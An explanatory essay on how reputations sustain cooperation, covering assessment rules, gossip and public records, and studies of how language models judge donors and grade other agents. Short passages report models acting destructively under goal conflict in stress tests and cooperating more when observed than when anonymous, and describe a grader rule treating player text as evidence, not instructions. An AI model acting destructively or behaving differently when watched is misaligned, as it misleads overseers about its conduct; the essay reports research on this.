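Under Simple Standing, h_G cannot fall below 0.875, because even independent opinions are mostly good. The difficulty is that Simple Standing has an upper limit on how valuable help can be. An onlooker who thinks badly of Bob doesn't mind whether Alice helps him, but one who thinks well of him will condemn a refusal. If help is valuable enough, Alice will therefore help Bob in case an onlooker thinks well of him, and agents that help everyone can spread. Stern Judging has no such limit, because onlookers who think badly of Bob will condemn Alice for helping him. But it requires h_G to be above one half, and it cannot raise h_G to that level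 on its own.

More agreement doesn't help every rule. Under Image Scoring, Δ_G and Δ_B are equal, so the two conditions can't both hold even if everyone agrees. Under Shunning, donors can have reason to follow their opinions, but only half of those opinions are good even when everyone agrees, so donors refuse half of all requests.

### Several onlookers who see the same act

Letting many agents watch the same interaction is one way to make their opinions match. If every agent sees every act, Simple Standing brings h_G to about 0.98 with 2% errors, and the share of good opinions rises from 87.5% to about 96%. Donors do best to follow their opinions when errors are rare and *b*/*c* is between about 1 and 2. In simulations, residents also earned more than agents that helped at random, so those agents could no longer spread by chance.

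The upper limit of about 2 may partly explain why Simple Standing did so badly in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, where the benefit was 5 times the cost. However, those simulations also had more errors and missed observations.

Under Stern Judging, h_G stays at 0.5 even if every agent sees every act, because onlookers who disagree about the recipient draw opposite conclusions from the same act. Murase and Hilbe also tried rules between strict and lenient, under which a donor who helps a bad recipient has some chance of being judged good. When that chance was about one half, roughly 90% of opinions were good, and cooperation was stable over a wide range of *b*/*c*. A fully strict rule creates too much disagreement, and a fully lenient one gives agents too little reason to refuse anyone help.

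With this intermediate rule, they then reduced the probability that each agent saw an act. The range of *b*/*c* narrowed, then disappeared as the number of onlookers approached one.

### Gossip

People who didn't see an act can ask someone who did. *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023) calculates how much gossip is needed for cooperation. Other researchers had often assumed that rapid gossip would produce agreement, without modelling how.

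In the model, all agents play the donation game with one another. Each agent then judges each donor by one randomly chosen act, so opinions start out independent. Next, agents gossip for *T* rounds. In each round, every agent picks a random peer and copies that peer's opinion of a given person. The amount of gossip is τ = *T*/*N*, where *N* is the population size, and this gossip multiplies the share of pairs that disagree by *e*^(−τ). Agents then observe one another again, and the cycle repeats until reputations settle.

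Gossip doesn't directly change the average opinion. If 80% of the population think well of Bob, the expected share afterwards is still 80%. But donors and onlookers then agree more often, so fewer refusals look unjustified. In Murase and Hilbe's version of the equations, with 2% errors in judgement, the share of good opinions under Stern Judging settles at 50% without gossip, 72% when τ is 0.4 and 94% when τ is 1.

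In the second version of the model, agents consult a single source. Each agent adopts the source's opinion of a person with probability *Q* and otherwise keeps its own. Disagreement then falls by a factor of 1 − *Q*², since two agents are sure to agree only if both consulted the source. The two kinds of gossip have exactly the same effect when

τ = −log(1 − *Q*²)

where log is the natural logarithm.

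Kawakatsu and colleagues focus on Stern Judging. Without gossip, a population that starts with agents who always help, never help or follow their opinions always ends up with nobody helping. With enough gossip, a population that follows its opinions can resist the other two. The threshold is

τ* = log[(2 − *r* / (*r* − 1/(2(1 − *u*)))) × *r* / (*r* − *r*\*)]

where *r* is *b*/*c*, *u* is the probability that an onlooker makes a mistake, and *r*\* is the lowest *b*/*c* that would be enough if everyone agreed. The next table applies this formula with 2% errors in judgement and 2% of intended help failing, which puts *r*\* at 1.06.

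| *b*/*c* | τ* | Rounds of gossip among 100 agents | Chance of consulting a single source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.2** | 0.82 | 82 | 75% |
| **2** | 0.34 | 34 | 54% |
| **5** | 0.12 | 12 | 33% |
| **10** | 0.06 | 6 | 24% |

The more valuable help is, the less gossip the population needs. But passing this threshold does not guarantee cooperation. When Kawakatsu and colleagues set *b*/*c* to 5 and τ to 0.4, well above the threshold, the members of a population could end up either acting on their opinions or never helping, depending on where the population started.

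The number of rounds of gossip needed grows with the population. When *b*/*c* is 5, 1,000 agents would need about 118 rounds after each set of observations, while the required chance of consulting a single source would stay at 33%. This suggests that large populations will agree more easily through a common source than through conversation. Murase and Hilbe similarly suggest that the difficulty of aligning opinions may limit how large a cooperative group can grow.

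Gossip helps Simple Standing too, but at different values of *b*/*c*. When τ is 0.4 and onlookers err 2% of the time, Simple Standing is stable under Murase and Hilbe's conditions if *b*/*c* is between 1.08 and 1.64, and Stern Judging is stable if it is above 1.66. The better rule for a gossiping village may therefore depend on how valuable its members' favours are.

### Judging from the donor's point of view

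In the earlier example with Alice's group, Dana wrongly thought Bob was bad, so she condemned Alice for helping him. Dana could instead have judged Alice by Alice's own opinion of Bob. Alice thought he was good, so Dana would have approved of her helping him. Dana's mistake would then have affected only Bob.

In *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019) model onlookers who judge a donor using the donor's opinion of the recipient with probability *E*, and their own opinion otherwise. They call this empathy, meaning taking another person's perspective without necessarily sharing their feelings. When *E* is 1, onlookers can still disagree about the recipient, but this no longer affects their verdict on the donor, and the results are the same as in a population with no disagreements.

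In simulations with 100 agents, Stern Judging produced the most cooperation when *E* was high. When *E* was close to 0, it did poorly, and Image Scoring and Simple Standing did better. Image Scoring gave the same results at every value of *E* because its followers ignore the recipient's reputation.

Kawakatsu and colleagues point out that *E* has the same mathematical effect as *Q*² in their model of a single source, so the thresholds for gossip also give thresholds for empathy under Stern Judging. Onlookers need to take the donor's view about 11% of the time if *b*/*c* is 5, and about 56% of the time if it is 1.2.

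Radzvilavicius and colleagues also let agents copy the empathy level of others who earned more. Under Stern Judging, a population that started with enough empathy moved towards a level above one half and stayed there. One that started with too little lost it all, and agents that never helped then took over. Shunning also had a tipping point, above which empathy rose to 1. Under Simple Standing, agents that always helped coexisted with agents that followed their opinions. In the long run, this mixture lost its empathy and became vulnerable to agents that never helped.

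These results depend on onlookers knowing what the donor really thinks. In the model, agents that never help also have opinions of others, and an empathetic onlooker can see that they refused someone they thought was good. A real free-rider could claim to have thought badly of everyone he refused. Taking the donor's view will work better where donors have to state their opinions before anyone asks them for help.

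### A public body

A village could also appoint someone to keep a list of reputations. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) notes that communities have historically built institutions to broadcast information about people's behaviour, and that online shoppers now rely on similar reputation scores when dealing with strangers.

If the list records one person's verdicts and villagers consult it independently, it has the same effect as Kawakatsu and colleagues' single source. When *b*/*c* is 5, Stern Judging becomes stable once villagers use the list more than a third of the time. If everyone always uses it, h_G is 1, and *b*/*c* only needs to exceed 1.06.

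The keeper of the list will miss many acts. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) shows that this does not affect whether cooperation is stable. If the keeper sees one act in four, a donor is only a quarter as likely to receive a new verdict, but each verdict lasts four times as long on average, so the two effects cancel out. Missed acts caused trouble in Murase and Hilbe's simulations because different agents missed different ones, whereas with a single keeper everyone relies on the same incomplete record.

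Losing access to the record is worse. Suppose villagers can look up a person's reputation only with probability *q*, and otherwise treat that person as unknown. Kim and Murase show that a cooperative population has to help unknown people, so people with bad reputations lose help only when others can look them up. If refusing a good person always earns a bad reputation, *b*/*c* has to exceed 1/*q*. If the record is available half the time, the benefit of help must be more than twice its cost. Kim and Murase find that villagers can sustain cooperation over a wider range of conditions if they can also punish people with bad reputations at a cost to themselves.

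### Looking at more than one act

Agents can also reduce disagreement by reacting less strongly to a single act. Suppose Charlie scores Bob from 0 to 5 and thinks well of him if the score is at least 3. If Bob has a score of 5 and Charlie misreads one of his acts as bad, the score falls to 4 and Charlie still helps him. If Charlie could only rate Bob good or bad, the same mistake would have led him to refuse to help.

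Kawakatsu and colleagues list quantitative assessment, which Schmid and others studied in 2023, among the ways to maintain cooperation when agents keep their own opinions. Some evidence also suggests that people use more than two grades. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* reports an experiment with 18 scenarios in which participants gave neutral ratings to recipients they knew nothing about. But finer grades alone are not enough. Murase and Hilbe's proof extends to any number of grades, so Alice still gains nothing by acting on her score for Bob if it is unrelated to Charlie's.

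In models, onlookers can also sustain cooperation if they judge someone on several actions and forgive some bad ones. Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reports that a team including Kawakatsu and Plotkin published this result in *Nature* and calls the method "look twice, forgive once".

A calculation shows why this could help Stern Judging. Suppose half of all opinions are good and independent of one another. One look at a donor who follows their own opinions produces a good verdict half the time. If onlookers instead look at two acts and require only one to seem good, the share of good verdicts rises to

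1 − 0.5² = 75%

Donors and onlookers then agree about recipients more often, so more acts seem good in the next round. With a 2% error rate, more than 99% of opinions are eventually good. An agent that never helps is still judged good only about 4% of the time.

Forgiving acts at random, as Schmid and colleagues' agents did, made matters slightly worse. Looking at two of a donor's acts works better because it mainly benefits donors whose other act was good. But if opinions are independent, an agent that helps at random as often as everyone else would still do as well as the others, because observers can't tell, even from two acts, whether a donor is following an opinion.

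### Agreement without accuracy

Agents can all agree on something false. Suppose 30% of the village wrongly thinks that Paul is a cheat. If villagers copy one another's opinions until they all agree, there is a 30% chance that everyone ends up thinking he is a cheat, because copying spreads existing opinions without testing them against anything Paul did. A public list that is wrong about Paul can give everyone the same false opinion in a single step.

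Such mistakes also make cooperation harder to sustain. Even if everyone agrees, *b*/*c* must exceed 1/(1 − 2*u*), where *u* is the probability of a wrong verdict. The threshold is 1.04 when 2% of verdicts are wrong, 2 when 25% are wrong and 10 when 45% are wrong. If verdicts are no better than a coin toss, a donor has no reason to try to earn a good one, even if everyone would share it. Cooperation therefore requires some accuracy as well as agreement, but it can survive many wrong verdicts if *b*/*c* is high enough.

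Errors in these calculations are as likely to favour someone as to harm them, but gossip is often more biased. Kawakatsu and colleagues find that biased gossip, in which agents pass on false information about someone's standing, can help or hinder cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* lists dishonest gossip, and how people form a reputation from imperfect and biased reports, among the field's unsolved problems. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* argues that gossip can explain cooperation only if it contains real information.

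Experiments suggest that gossip can help cooperation when people have seen the behaviour they describe. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) had participants play four rounds of a public goods game, in which people choose how much to contribute to a pot that benefits their group. Some could send notes about group members to those members' future partners. This option increased contributions and earnings. The option to pay to punish others reduced earnings and had no overall effect on contributions. But the motive for gossip may matter, as *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* concludes.

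Checking a rumour with a second person helps only if that person has separate evidence. If two villagers saw Paul do different things and each has a 10% chance of being wrong about him, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If both heard the story from Dana, the chance that both are wrong is still 10%.

The incentives in these models also discourage agents from resisting a false consensus. Murase and Hilbe point out that Alice earns more the more closely her opinions match Charlie's, whether or not Charlie is right. Suppose everyone except Alice wrongly thinks Bob is bad, and that *c* is 1 and *b* is 5. Under Stern Judging, helping Bob costs Alice 1 and lowers her chance of a good verdict from 98% to 2%, so she expects to lose

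1 + 0.96 × 5 = 5.8

compared with refusing him. Under Simple Standing, the others don't hold it against her, and standing by Bob costs her only the 1 she spends on helping him. It also lets them see her treat Bob as someone worth helping, although nothing in the rule makes them reconsider him until he helps somebody himself.

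## How language models judge cooperation

Alice's neighbours could also ask a language model what to think of her. If they all consult the same model and accept its answers, its assessment rule becomes the village's shared standard, even though nobody there chose it. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), Pires, Samson and colleagues worked out which rules 21 models apply and then simulated populations that adopted those rules.

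### Twenty-one models judge a donor

Each prompt introduced two people and told the model that it had previously thought the recipient good or bad. The prompt then described the donor either helping the recipient or not, and asked for a one-word opinion of the donor, "good" or "bad". Pires and colleagues combined 240 ordered pairs of names with nine contexts, five wordings, two actions and two reputations, which makes

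240 × 9 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 43,200

prompts. For each model, they calculated how often the donor came out as good in each of the four combinations of action and reputation. A model that followed one of the standard rules exactly would score either 0% or 100% in all four.

Nearly all the models agreed when the recipient was good. Nineteen approved of helping in practically every case, and the other two in 96% and 85% of cases. Twenty of the 21 approved of at most a quarter of refusals to help a good recipient. The exception was Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, which approved of 85% of these refusals and of nearly everything else.

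They disagreed much more when the recipient was bad. The next table shows how often some of the models called the donor good.

| | Helps bad recipient | Refuses bad recipient | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi-3.5 Mini** | 100.0% | 3.0% | Image Scoring |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 95.6% | 13.5% | Image Scoring |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 100.0% | 31.1% | Between Image Scoring and Simple Standing |
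| **GPT-4o** | 99.7% | 68.5% | Between Image Scoring and Simple Standing |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 97.0% | 73.4% | Simple Standing |
| **Grok 2** | 72.3% | 50.6% | None |
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 62.0% | 69.9% | None |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 61.4% | 1.3% | Between Image Scoring and Shunning |
| **Gemma 2 27B** | 46.1% | 0.7% | Between Image Scoring and Shunning |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 26.5% | 82.6% | Stern Judging |

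If a villager described Iris as bad and asked about Jonas's refusal, Phi-3.5 Mini would nearly always side with Marta, and Llama 3.3 70B would usually side with Viktor.

In most model families, newer and larger versions more often approved of refusing bad recipients, which moved them from Image Scoring towards Simple Standing. The Llama and Gemma families did not follow this pattern. The effects of age and size are also hard to separate. Of the two Qwen 2.5 models, which belong to the same generation, the larger approved of 30.2% of these refusals and the smaller approved of 20.6%.

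Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, especially when the donor had refused to help or the prompt didn't mention costs and benefits. The researchers left these replies out, so each model's scores cover only the prompts it answered. Declining may have been the best response to some prompts, since an onlooker who knows only that somebody refused to help "with a problem" has little basis for a verdict.

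### Names and circumstances

The prompts used 16 names typical of men and women from four parts of the world. Averaged over all models, the share of good verdicts changed by up to almost 10% depending on the gender or apparent region of the donor and recipient. Models were more lenient towards a woman who refused to help a man, and harsher towards a man who refused to help a woman. Regional differences were larger when the donor and recipient seemed to come from different regions.

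The situation affected the models' verdicts more than the names did. Models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the prompt named a specific need, such as money for food, and stated that the help was worth more than it cost. A villager could defend this difference, because refusing to feed someone is worse than refusing an unspecified favour. Changing the verdict because the donor is called Omar instead of Liam is much harder to defend.

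Because models are sensitive to wording, people who consult the same model can also end up disagreeing. Suppose Charlie writes that Bob asked Alice for help and she refused, while Dana writes that Bob had no money for food and Alice wouldn't give him any. Both descriptions may be accurate, but Charlie is more likely to think well of Alice after reading the model's answer.

### Populations that adopt a model's rule

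For the second stage, Pires and colleagues simulated 100 agents playing the donation game, with a benefit 5 times the cost. Much as in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, the agents switched among always helping, never helping and acting on reputations, and they tried a random strategy 1% of the time. Intended help failed 1% of the time, and onlookers misremembered 1% of verdicts. The cooperation index is the long-run average probability that a donor helps.

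Under public reputations, with donors who met good recipients judged as the leading eight prescribe, the index was as follows:

| Rule | Cooperation index |
|---|---|
| **Stern Judging** | 0.96 |
| **Simple Standing** | 0.75 |
| **Image Scoring** | 0.51 |
| **Shunning** | 0.24 |

Most of the models fall between Image Scoring and Simple Standing, an index of about 0.5 to 0.75. Only Llama 3.3 70B is close enough to Stern Judging to reach the highest level.

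The researchers then used each model's measured verdicts on good recipients too, and small differences in these verdicts greatly affected the amount of cooperation. GPT-4o is fairly close to Simple Standing, but its rule produced little cooperation because it approved of about 20% of refusals to help good recipients. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge donors to bad recipients similarly, yet their rules led to very different amounts of cooperation. Phi-4 approved of refusing a good recipient 3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 25% of the time. Grok 2 never approved of such refusals, and its rule sustained high cooperation even though it matched none of the standard rules.

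The ranking reversed when agents kept their own opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's rule, the best under public reputations, produced almost no cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule had been only moderately successful, but it lost little cooperation. A disagreement about a recipient spreads to the donor under Stern Judging but not under Image Scoring, and the two models' scores differ in the same way. Suppose Charlie thinks well of Bob, Dana thinks badly of him, and both ask the same model about Alice. The table shows the chance that the model tells each of them Alice is good.

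| | Charlie | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku, Alice helps Bob** | 100.0% | 95.6% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku, Alice refuses Bob** | 0.4% | 13.5% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B, Alice helps Bob** | 100.0% | 26.5% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B, Alice refuses Bob** | 2.2% | 82.6% |

These simulations assume that everyone consults one model and always accepts its verdict. They also treat the model's average score as a probability and draw each verdict independently. But the researchers ran the models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most likely answer, so most of the variation came from differences between prompts. Neighbours would probably agree more often than the simulated agents did if they typed the same question, but might not if they described the event differently.

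Pires and colleagues suggest that future work should look at populations that use several models. The measured scores give some idea of what could happen. Suppose everyone agrees that Bob is bad and Alice refuses to help him. If Charlie now asks Claude 3.5 Haiku and Dana asks Llama 3.3 70B, and the answers are independent, the chance that they receive opposite verdicts is

0.135 × 0.174 + 0.865 × 0.826 = 0.74

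so choosing different models could divide them about Alice even though they have the same opinion of Bob.

### Changing the rule with a prompt

Someone who dislikes a model's rule can try to change it with instructions. Pires and colleagues tested four additions to the prompt on four of the models:

- Empathising asked the model to consider what it would have done in the donor's place.
- Universalisation asked what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged by the same reasoning.
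- Signalling asked whether the verdict clearly rewarded cooperative behaviour and discouraged the opposite.
- Motivation told the model that its verdict could affect whether others help, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation.

The next table gives the share of refusals to help bad recipients that each model approved of.

| | No addition | Empathising | Universalisation | Signalling | Motivation |
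|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 69.9% | 67.7% | 43.2% | 29.7% | 44.3% |
| **Phi-4** | 52.9% | 84.4% | 47.0% | 36.7% | 48.2% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 20.6% | 13.6% | 15.1% | 15.3% | 14.5% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The researchers found that signalling and motivation had the most consistent effects. Both made every model approve less often of refusals to help. Motivation also made Gemini 1.5 Pro (from about 62% to 87%) and Llama 3.1 8B (from 61% to 83%) approve more often of helping bad recipients, which the other two models already approved of every time. Motivation therefore moved all four models towards Image Scoring.

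Empathising affected each model differently. Phi-4 judged donors who refused much less harshly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgments hardly changed. Llama 3.1 8B's judgments became harsher, and its approval of helping a good recipient fell from 85% to 43%. Universalisation, in which the model was asked to imagine everyone judging as it did, lowered that figure to 2%, and Llama judged almost everybody to be bad.

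The motivation prompt also shows that a model given a goal may not find the rule that best serves it. When told to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards Image Scoring, which has an index of 0.51 under public reputations, compared with 0.96 for Stern Judging. Image Scoring was the better choice only if opinions were private, and the prompt didn't specify whether they were.

### Judging someone in a group

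Many disputes about cooperation involve more than two people. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied a game in which three players each decide whether to put 1 into a pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor *R* and divides it equally among all three. Suppose *R* is 1.5:

| | Each contributor's payoff | Each non-contributor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
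| **All three contribute** | 0.5 | – |
| **Two contribute** | 0 | 1 |
| **One contributes** | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Nobody contributes** | – | 0 |

Wei and colleagues searched 262,144 combinations of an assessment rule and a strategy for those that kept cooperation high and stable even when *R* was only slightly above 1. They found 128, which they sum up as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players must contribute if both of the others are good, and a good player may refuse if exactly one of the others is bad. The verdicts on good players who meet two bad ones can vary freely, because bad players are rare in a cooperative population, so two seldom land in the same group.

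Between September and December 2025, the researchers then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in this game, 50 times for each situation. When given only the basic facts of the game, both models stayed close to Image Scoring. They approved of players who contributed and disapproved of those who didn't, almost regardless of reputations. The researchers had replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with the neutral labels X and Y, but their prompt described X as choosing to "voluntarily shoulder a personal burden to enable a shared group outcome". This wording makes contributing sound admirable, which may have encouraged the models to approve of it.

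Two longer prompts made the models somewhat more willing to approve of refusals. One summarised what the leading eight have in common, and the other explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free-riding, and that refusing can sometimes be acceptable. Approval rose mainly when both of the other players were bad. When only one was bad, the models approved of a good player's refusal in only a minority of cases.

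Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to prevent exploitation reliably. That conclusion depends on their assumption that everyone shares the same opinion of each player. In the two-player simulations, only rules close to Image Scoring sustained any cooperation when opinions were private. The models' reluctance to approve of refusals is also defensible. If one good player refuses to contribute because of the bad player and the other good player contributes anyway, the contributor's payoff falls from 0 to −0.5. An evaluator who takes that loss into account could reasonably call the refusal uncooperative.

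The two sets of tests don't show a trend over time. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o and stayed closer to Image Scoring, but it was tested on a different game and with a different question, whether an action was "acceptable". Developers have since released newer versions of both models, so these findings describe the models of 2025.

### Grading other agents by a written rubric

Developers also use language models to grade the behaviour of other models, and they can write the criterion in advance. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026), an October preprint from the company Fleet AI, describes a system that builds or modifies text games to give a model a chance to behave in a specified way. The system writes one rubric for each behaviour before choosing any games, and a judging model applies that rubric to the record of every game.

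The rubric defines cooperation as coordinating actions with another agent to achieve a mutually beneficial outcome. The judging model has to answer three questions separately:

1. Did the player make a concrete attempt to coordinate, even if the attempt failed or the other player rejected it?
2. Did the coordination take place?
3. Did it produce a mutually beneficial outcome?

If Jonas offers Iris a day's help and she turns it down, he has only attempted to cooperate. If they work together all day and hail destroys the crop that evening, they have cooperated without success. Someone who cares about intentions and someone who cares about gains could therefore accept the same report but look at different lines of it.

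The judging model must cite numbered entries in the record to support a definite answer, and give no answer if the evidence is missing. Neither a player's claims nor a higher score is enough to show cooperation. The judging model must also treat everything the players write as evidence and never as instructions, which should make it harder for a player to persuade it to give a better grade. Where possible, a program also checks the game's records. A positive result from the program overrides the judging model, but a negative one doesn't, so the combined grade is biased towards finding the behaviour.

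Gu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 50 games designed to invite cooperation. Each model played each game three times. On average, the models attempted to cooperate in 79.6% of the episodes that had a clear grade. For 16 games, the researchers could compare the modified version with a matching control. The rate of attempts was 14.7 percentage points higher in the modified versions, but the 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 35.1, so the modifications may have had no effect.

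To check the grades, the researchers compared them with the verdicts of human reviewers who had the same criteria.

| | Judging model agreed with a reviewer | Two reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing games, modified** | 49 of 57 (86.0%) | 17 of 20 (85.0%) |
| **Newly invented games** | 48 of 54 (88.9%) | 23 of 29 (79.3%) |

The judging model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. However, the agreement rates combine six behaviours, including deception and sabotage, and cover only whether the player attempted them. They don't measure how well the judging model recognises successful cooperation. The comparison for newly invented games also used a different judging model, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

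Gu and colleagues also tried writing a special rubric for each game. These rubrics agreed with the reviewers in only 77.2% of the 57 cases from existing games, mostly because they failed to produce a verdict more often than the general rubric did. In the 49 cases where both kinds of rubric led to a verdict, the general one matched the reviewer 43 times and the special one 44 times. Writing a new rubric for every game therefore seems to have helped very little.

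### What a fixed rubric leaves open

A fixed rubric makes it easier to find out why two graders disagree. If both apply the same written definition to the same record, they can compare the entries they cited to see whether one missed something. The rubric also prevents a grader from changing the definition after learning who won.

The rubric doesn't settle what the words in the definition mean. Gu and colleagues report that in some games the judging model treated "beneficial" as meaning winning. In Avalon, a game of hidden roles, players carried out cooperative actions in 15 episodes, but the judging model counted only two as successes, mostly because the player who had cooperated was later assassinated. That player may still have done better than they would have alone. Whether the cooperation was beneficial depends on what the outcome is compared with, which the rubric doesn't specify.

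The rubric also doesn't specify who has to benefit besides the agents who coordinate. Two sellers who agree on a high price would satisfy it, and if they hid the agreement, they could also satisfy Fig's separate rubric for covert coordination. The cooperation rubric doesn't distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones, so Jonas's refusal would count as no attempt to cooperate, whatever Iris had done to Paul. Marta would be happy with this result, but Viktor would object that the rubric leaves out the fact that matters most to him.

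High agreement with human reviewers can't answer these objections, because the reviewers were also using the rubric. It shows that the reviewers and the judging model apply the criterion similarly, but not whether the reviewers would have chosen that criterion themselves.

### Do models act on their verdicts?

A model that condemns refusing to help may still refuse when it is the donor. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates three questions: whether it is right to report someone's wrongdoing, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The third answer is still only the model's statement about what it would do, which may not match its actual behavior.

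*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models endorsed in a questionnaire with the options they chose in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, but these choices matched their declared values only weakly. The 47 people in the study showed a similar gap. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites two other studies in which models' stated moral positions differed from their decisions. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap widens sharply when models act autonomously. In stress tests, models that did well on benchmarks of moral judgement sometimes acted destructively when their goals conflicted or they came under social pressure.

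Researchers have tested Llama 3.1 8B both as an onlooker and as a player, which allows a rough comparison between the two roles. As an onlooker, it approved of at most about 1% of refusals, whether the recipient was good or bad. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had it play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. This behavior fits a rule that condemns refusing even a bad recipient, although it leaves the model easy to exploit.

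Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour towards strangers fits its verdicts less well. In single rounds without information about the other player's reputation, Llama and Gemma 3 12B together cooperated only 20% of the time. If each played half of the rounds, Llama cooperated in at most 40% of its rounds. The two models also cooperated 37 percentage points more often with high-reputation opponents than with low-reputation ones. They therefore withheld cooperation selectively, which Llama judged negatively as an onlooker. But these rounds were prisoner's dilemmas rather than requests for help, and the published averages combine the two models, so this comparison can only suggest a mismatch.

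One reason for a mismatch is that a player has payoffs of its own, while an onlooker usually doesn't. Jung and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a small model trained to reason before answering, often worked out the expected payoff of a single round, which always favours defecting. When the researchers added a reminder that maximising one round's payoff may not maximise the total, the difference between the model's cooperation with generous and with exploitative opponents grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. A model's conduct can therefore change a great deal without any new moral argument.

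The three reasoning models in the study also cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when told that future opponents would see their choice than when told that it was anonymous. For Llama and Gemma, the difference was about 4 points. These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently, but an evaluator that has seen an agent act only in public could overestimate how often it helps when its choices are anonymous.

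## Which standards survive when several compete

A rule for judging others affects its followers' payoffs, because it determines whom they help and can change who thinks well of them. If agents copy the rules of those who do better, some rules will spread and others will disappear.

Suppose the village has two circles of friends. Marta's uses Image Scoring and Viktor's uses Stern Judging. The members of each circle talk constantly and share the same opinion of each villager, but the circles seldom talk to each other. Now and then, a villager compares how much help they have received and given with someone chosen at random. If that person has received more and given less, the villager may join their circle and adopt its rule and opinions, even without being persuaded that the rule is right.

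### Two groups with different rules

Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022) modelled this process in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*. Everyone plays the donation game with everyone else and helps those their own group considers good. Each group then looks at one random act by each person and updates its shared opinion of them. Intended help fails 2% of the time, and groups reach the wrong verdict 2% of the time. Finally, people compare their payoff with another person's and sometimes switch to that person's group, more often when that person is further ahead.

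Let g₁₂ be the share of group 1's members whom group 2 thinks good, and define g₁₁, g₂₁ and g₂₂ in the same way. When the groups are equally large, group 1 grows if

(*b* − *c*)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (*b* + *c*)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0

The first part covers help within groups. Each time one member helps another, their group gains *b* and loses *c*, so the group whose members think better of each other gains more. The second part covers help between groups. When someone in group 2 helps someone in group 1, group 1 gains *b* and group 2 loses *c*, so group 2 falls behind by *b* + *c*.

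The next table applies this to Stern Judging and three rivals, using Kessinger and colleagues' figures for the groups' opinions. The last column gives the left-hand side of the condition for *b* = 5 and *c* = 1.

| Rival rule | Stern judges' opinion of themselves | Rivals' opinion of themselves | Rivals' opinion of stern judges | Stern judges' opinion of rivals | Advantage of Stern Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
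| **Simple Standing** | 96% | 96% | 83% | 75% | 0.48 |
| **Image Scoring** | 96% | 73% | 78% | 65% | 1.70 |
| **Shunning** | 97% | 10% | 7% | 36% | 1.74 |

Stern Judging beats Simple Standing only because its followers are harsher towards outsiders. Both groups think equally well of themselves, but Simple Standing's followers help Stern Judging's followers more often than Stern Judging's followers help them. Image Scoring does worse because its followers think badly of each other for any refusal to help. Marta's circle would even think better of Viktor's circle (78%) than of itself (73%), because Viktor's circle helps more often.

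Stern Judging can usually take over from a starting share below one half, and against Image Scoring any starting share is enough. The exception is Shunning when help is worth little. If *b* is only twice *c*, the two parts of the condition cancel out (1 × 0.87 − 3 × 0.29 = 0), and Shunning can increase its share. As it does, the population becomes vulnerable to agents that never help.

If both groups use the same rule, the larger group usually wins, because its members share their opinions with more of the people they meet and so give less unreturned help. A rule can therefore win partly because it was already popular.

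*Stern-Judging* (2006) found that the same rule won in simulations where whole groups competed and a victorious group could replace a defeated one. Changing how groups competed affected how quickly the rule took over, but not which rule did. Kessinger and colleagues object that this setup lets a rule spread because it benefits the whole group, even if no individual would gain by adopting it. In their own model, each person who switches does so for a higher payoff.

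### When groups stay divided

Some earlier models found that different rules could coexist indefinitely. Kessinger and colleagues attribute this to the models' assumption that onlookers never make mistakes. If everyone in such a population acts on reputations, they all end up in good standing and help each other. The rules for judging people who deal with bad recipients are then never used, so nobody can gain by changing them.

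The two-group model with errors always ends with one group. Kessinger and colleagues suggest that real differences may last if people lose something by switching, if dealing with outsiders is especially rewarding, or if a rule is tied to other traits that affect how well people do. For example, a villager might have to leave a church to leave Marta's circle.

Permanent division can substantially reduce cooperation even when every group uses the same rule. If *b* is twice *c* and the whole population shares its opinions, agents using Stern Judging help each other more than 90% of the time. With two equal groups that form separate opinions, the rate falls to 71%. It falls further with three or more groups, and eventually agents that never help can spread. Helping declines much less under Simple Standing, which can keep such agents out however many groups there are.

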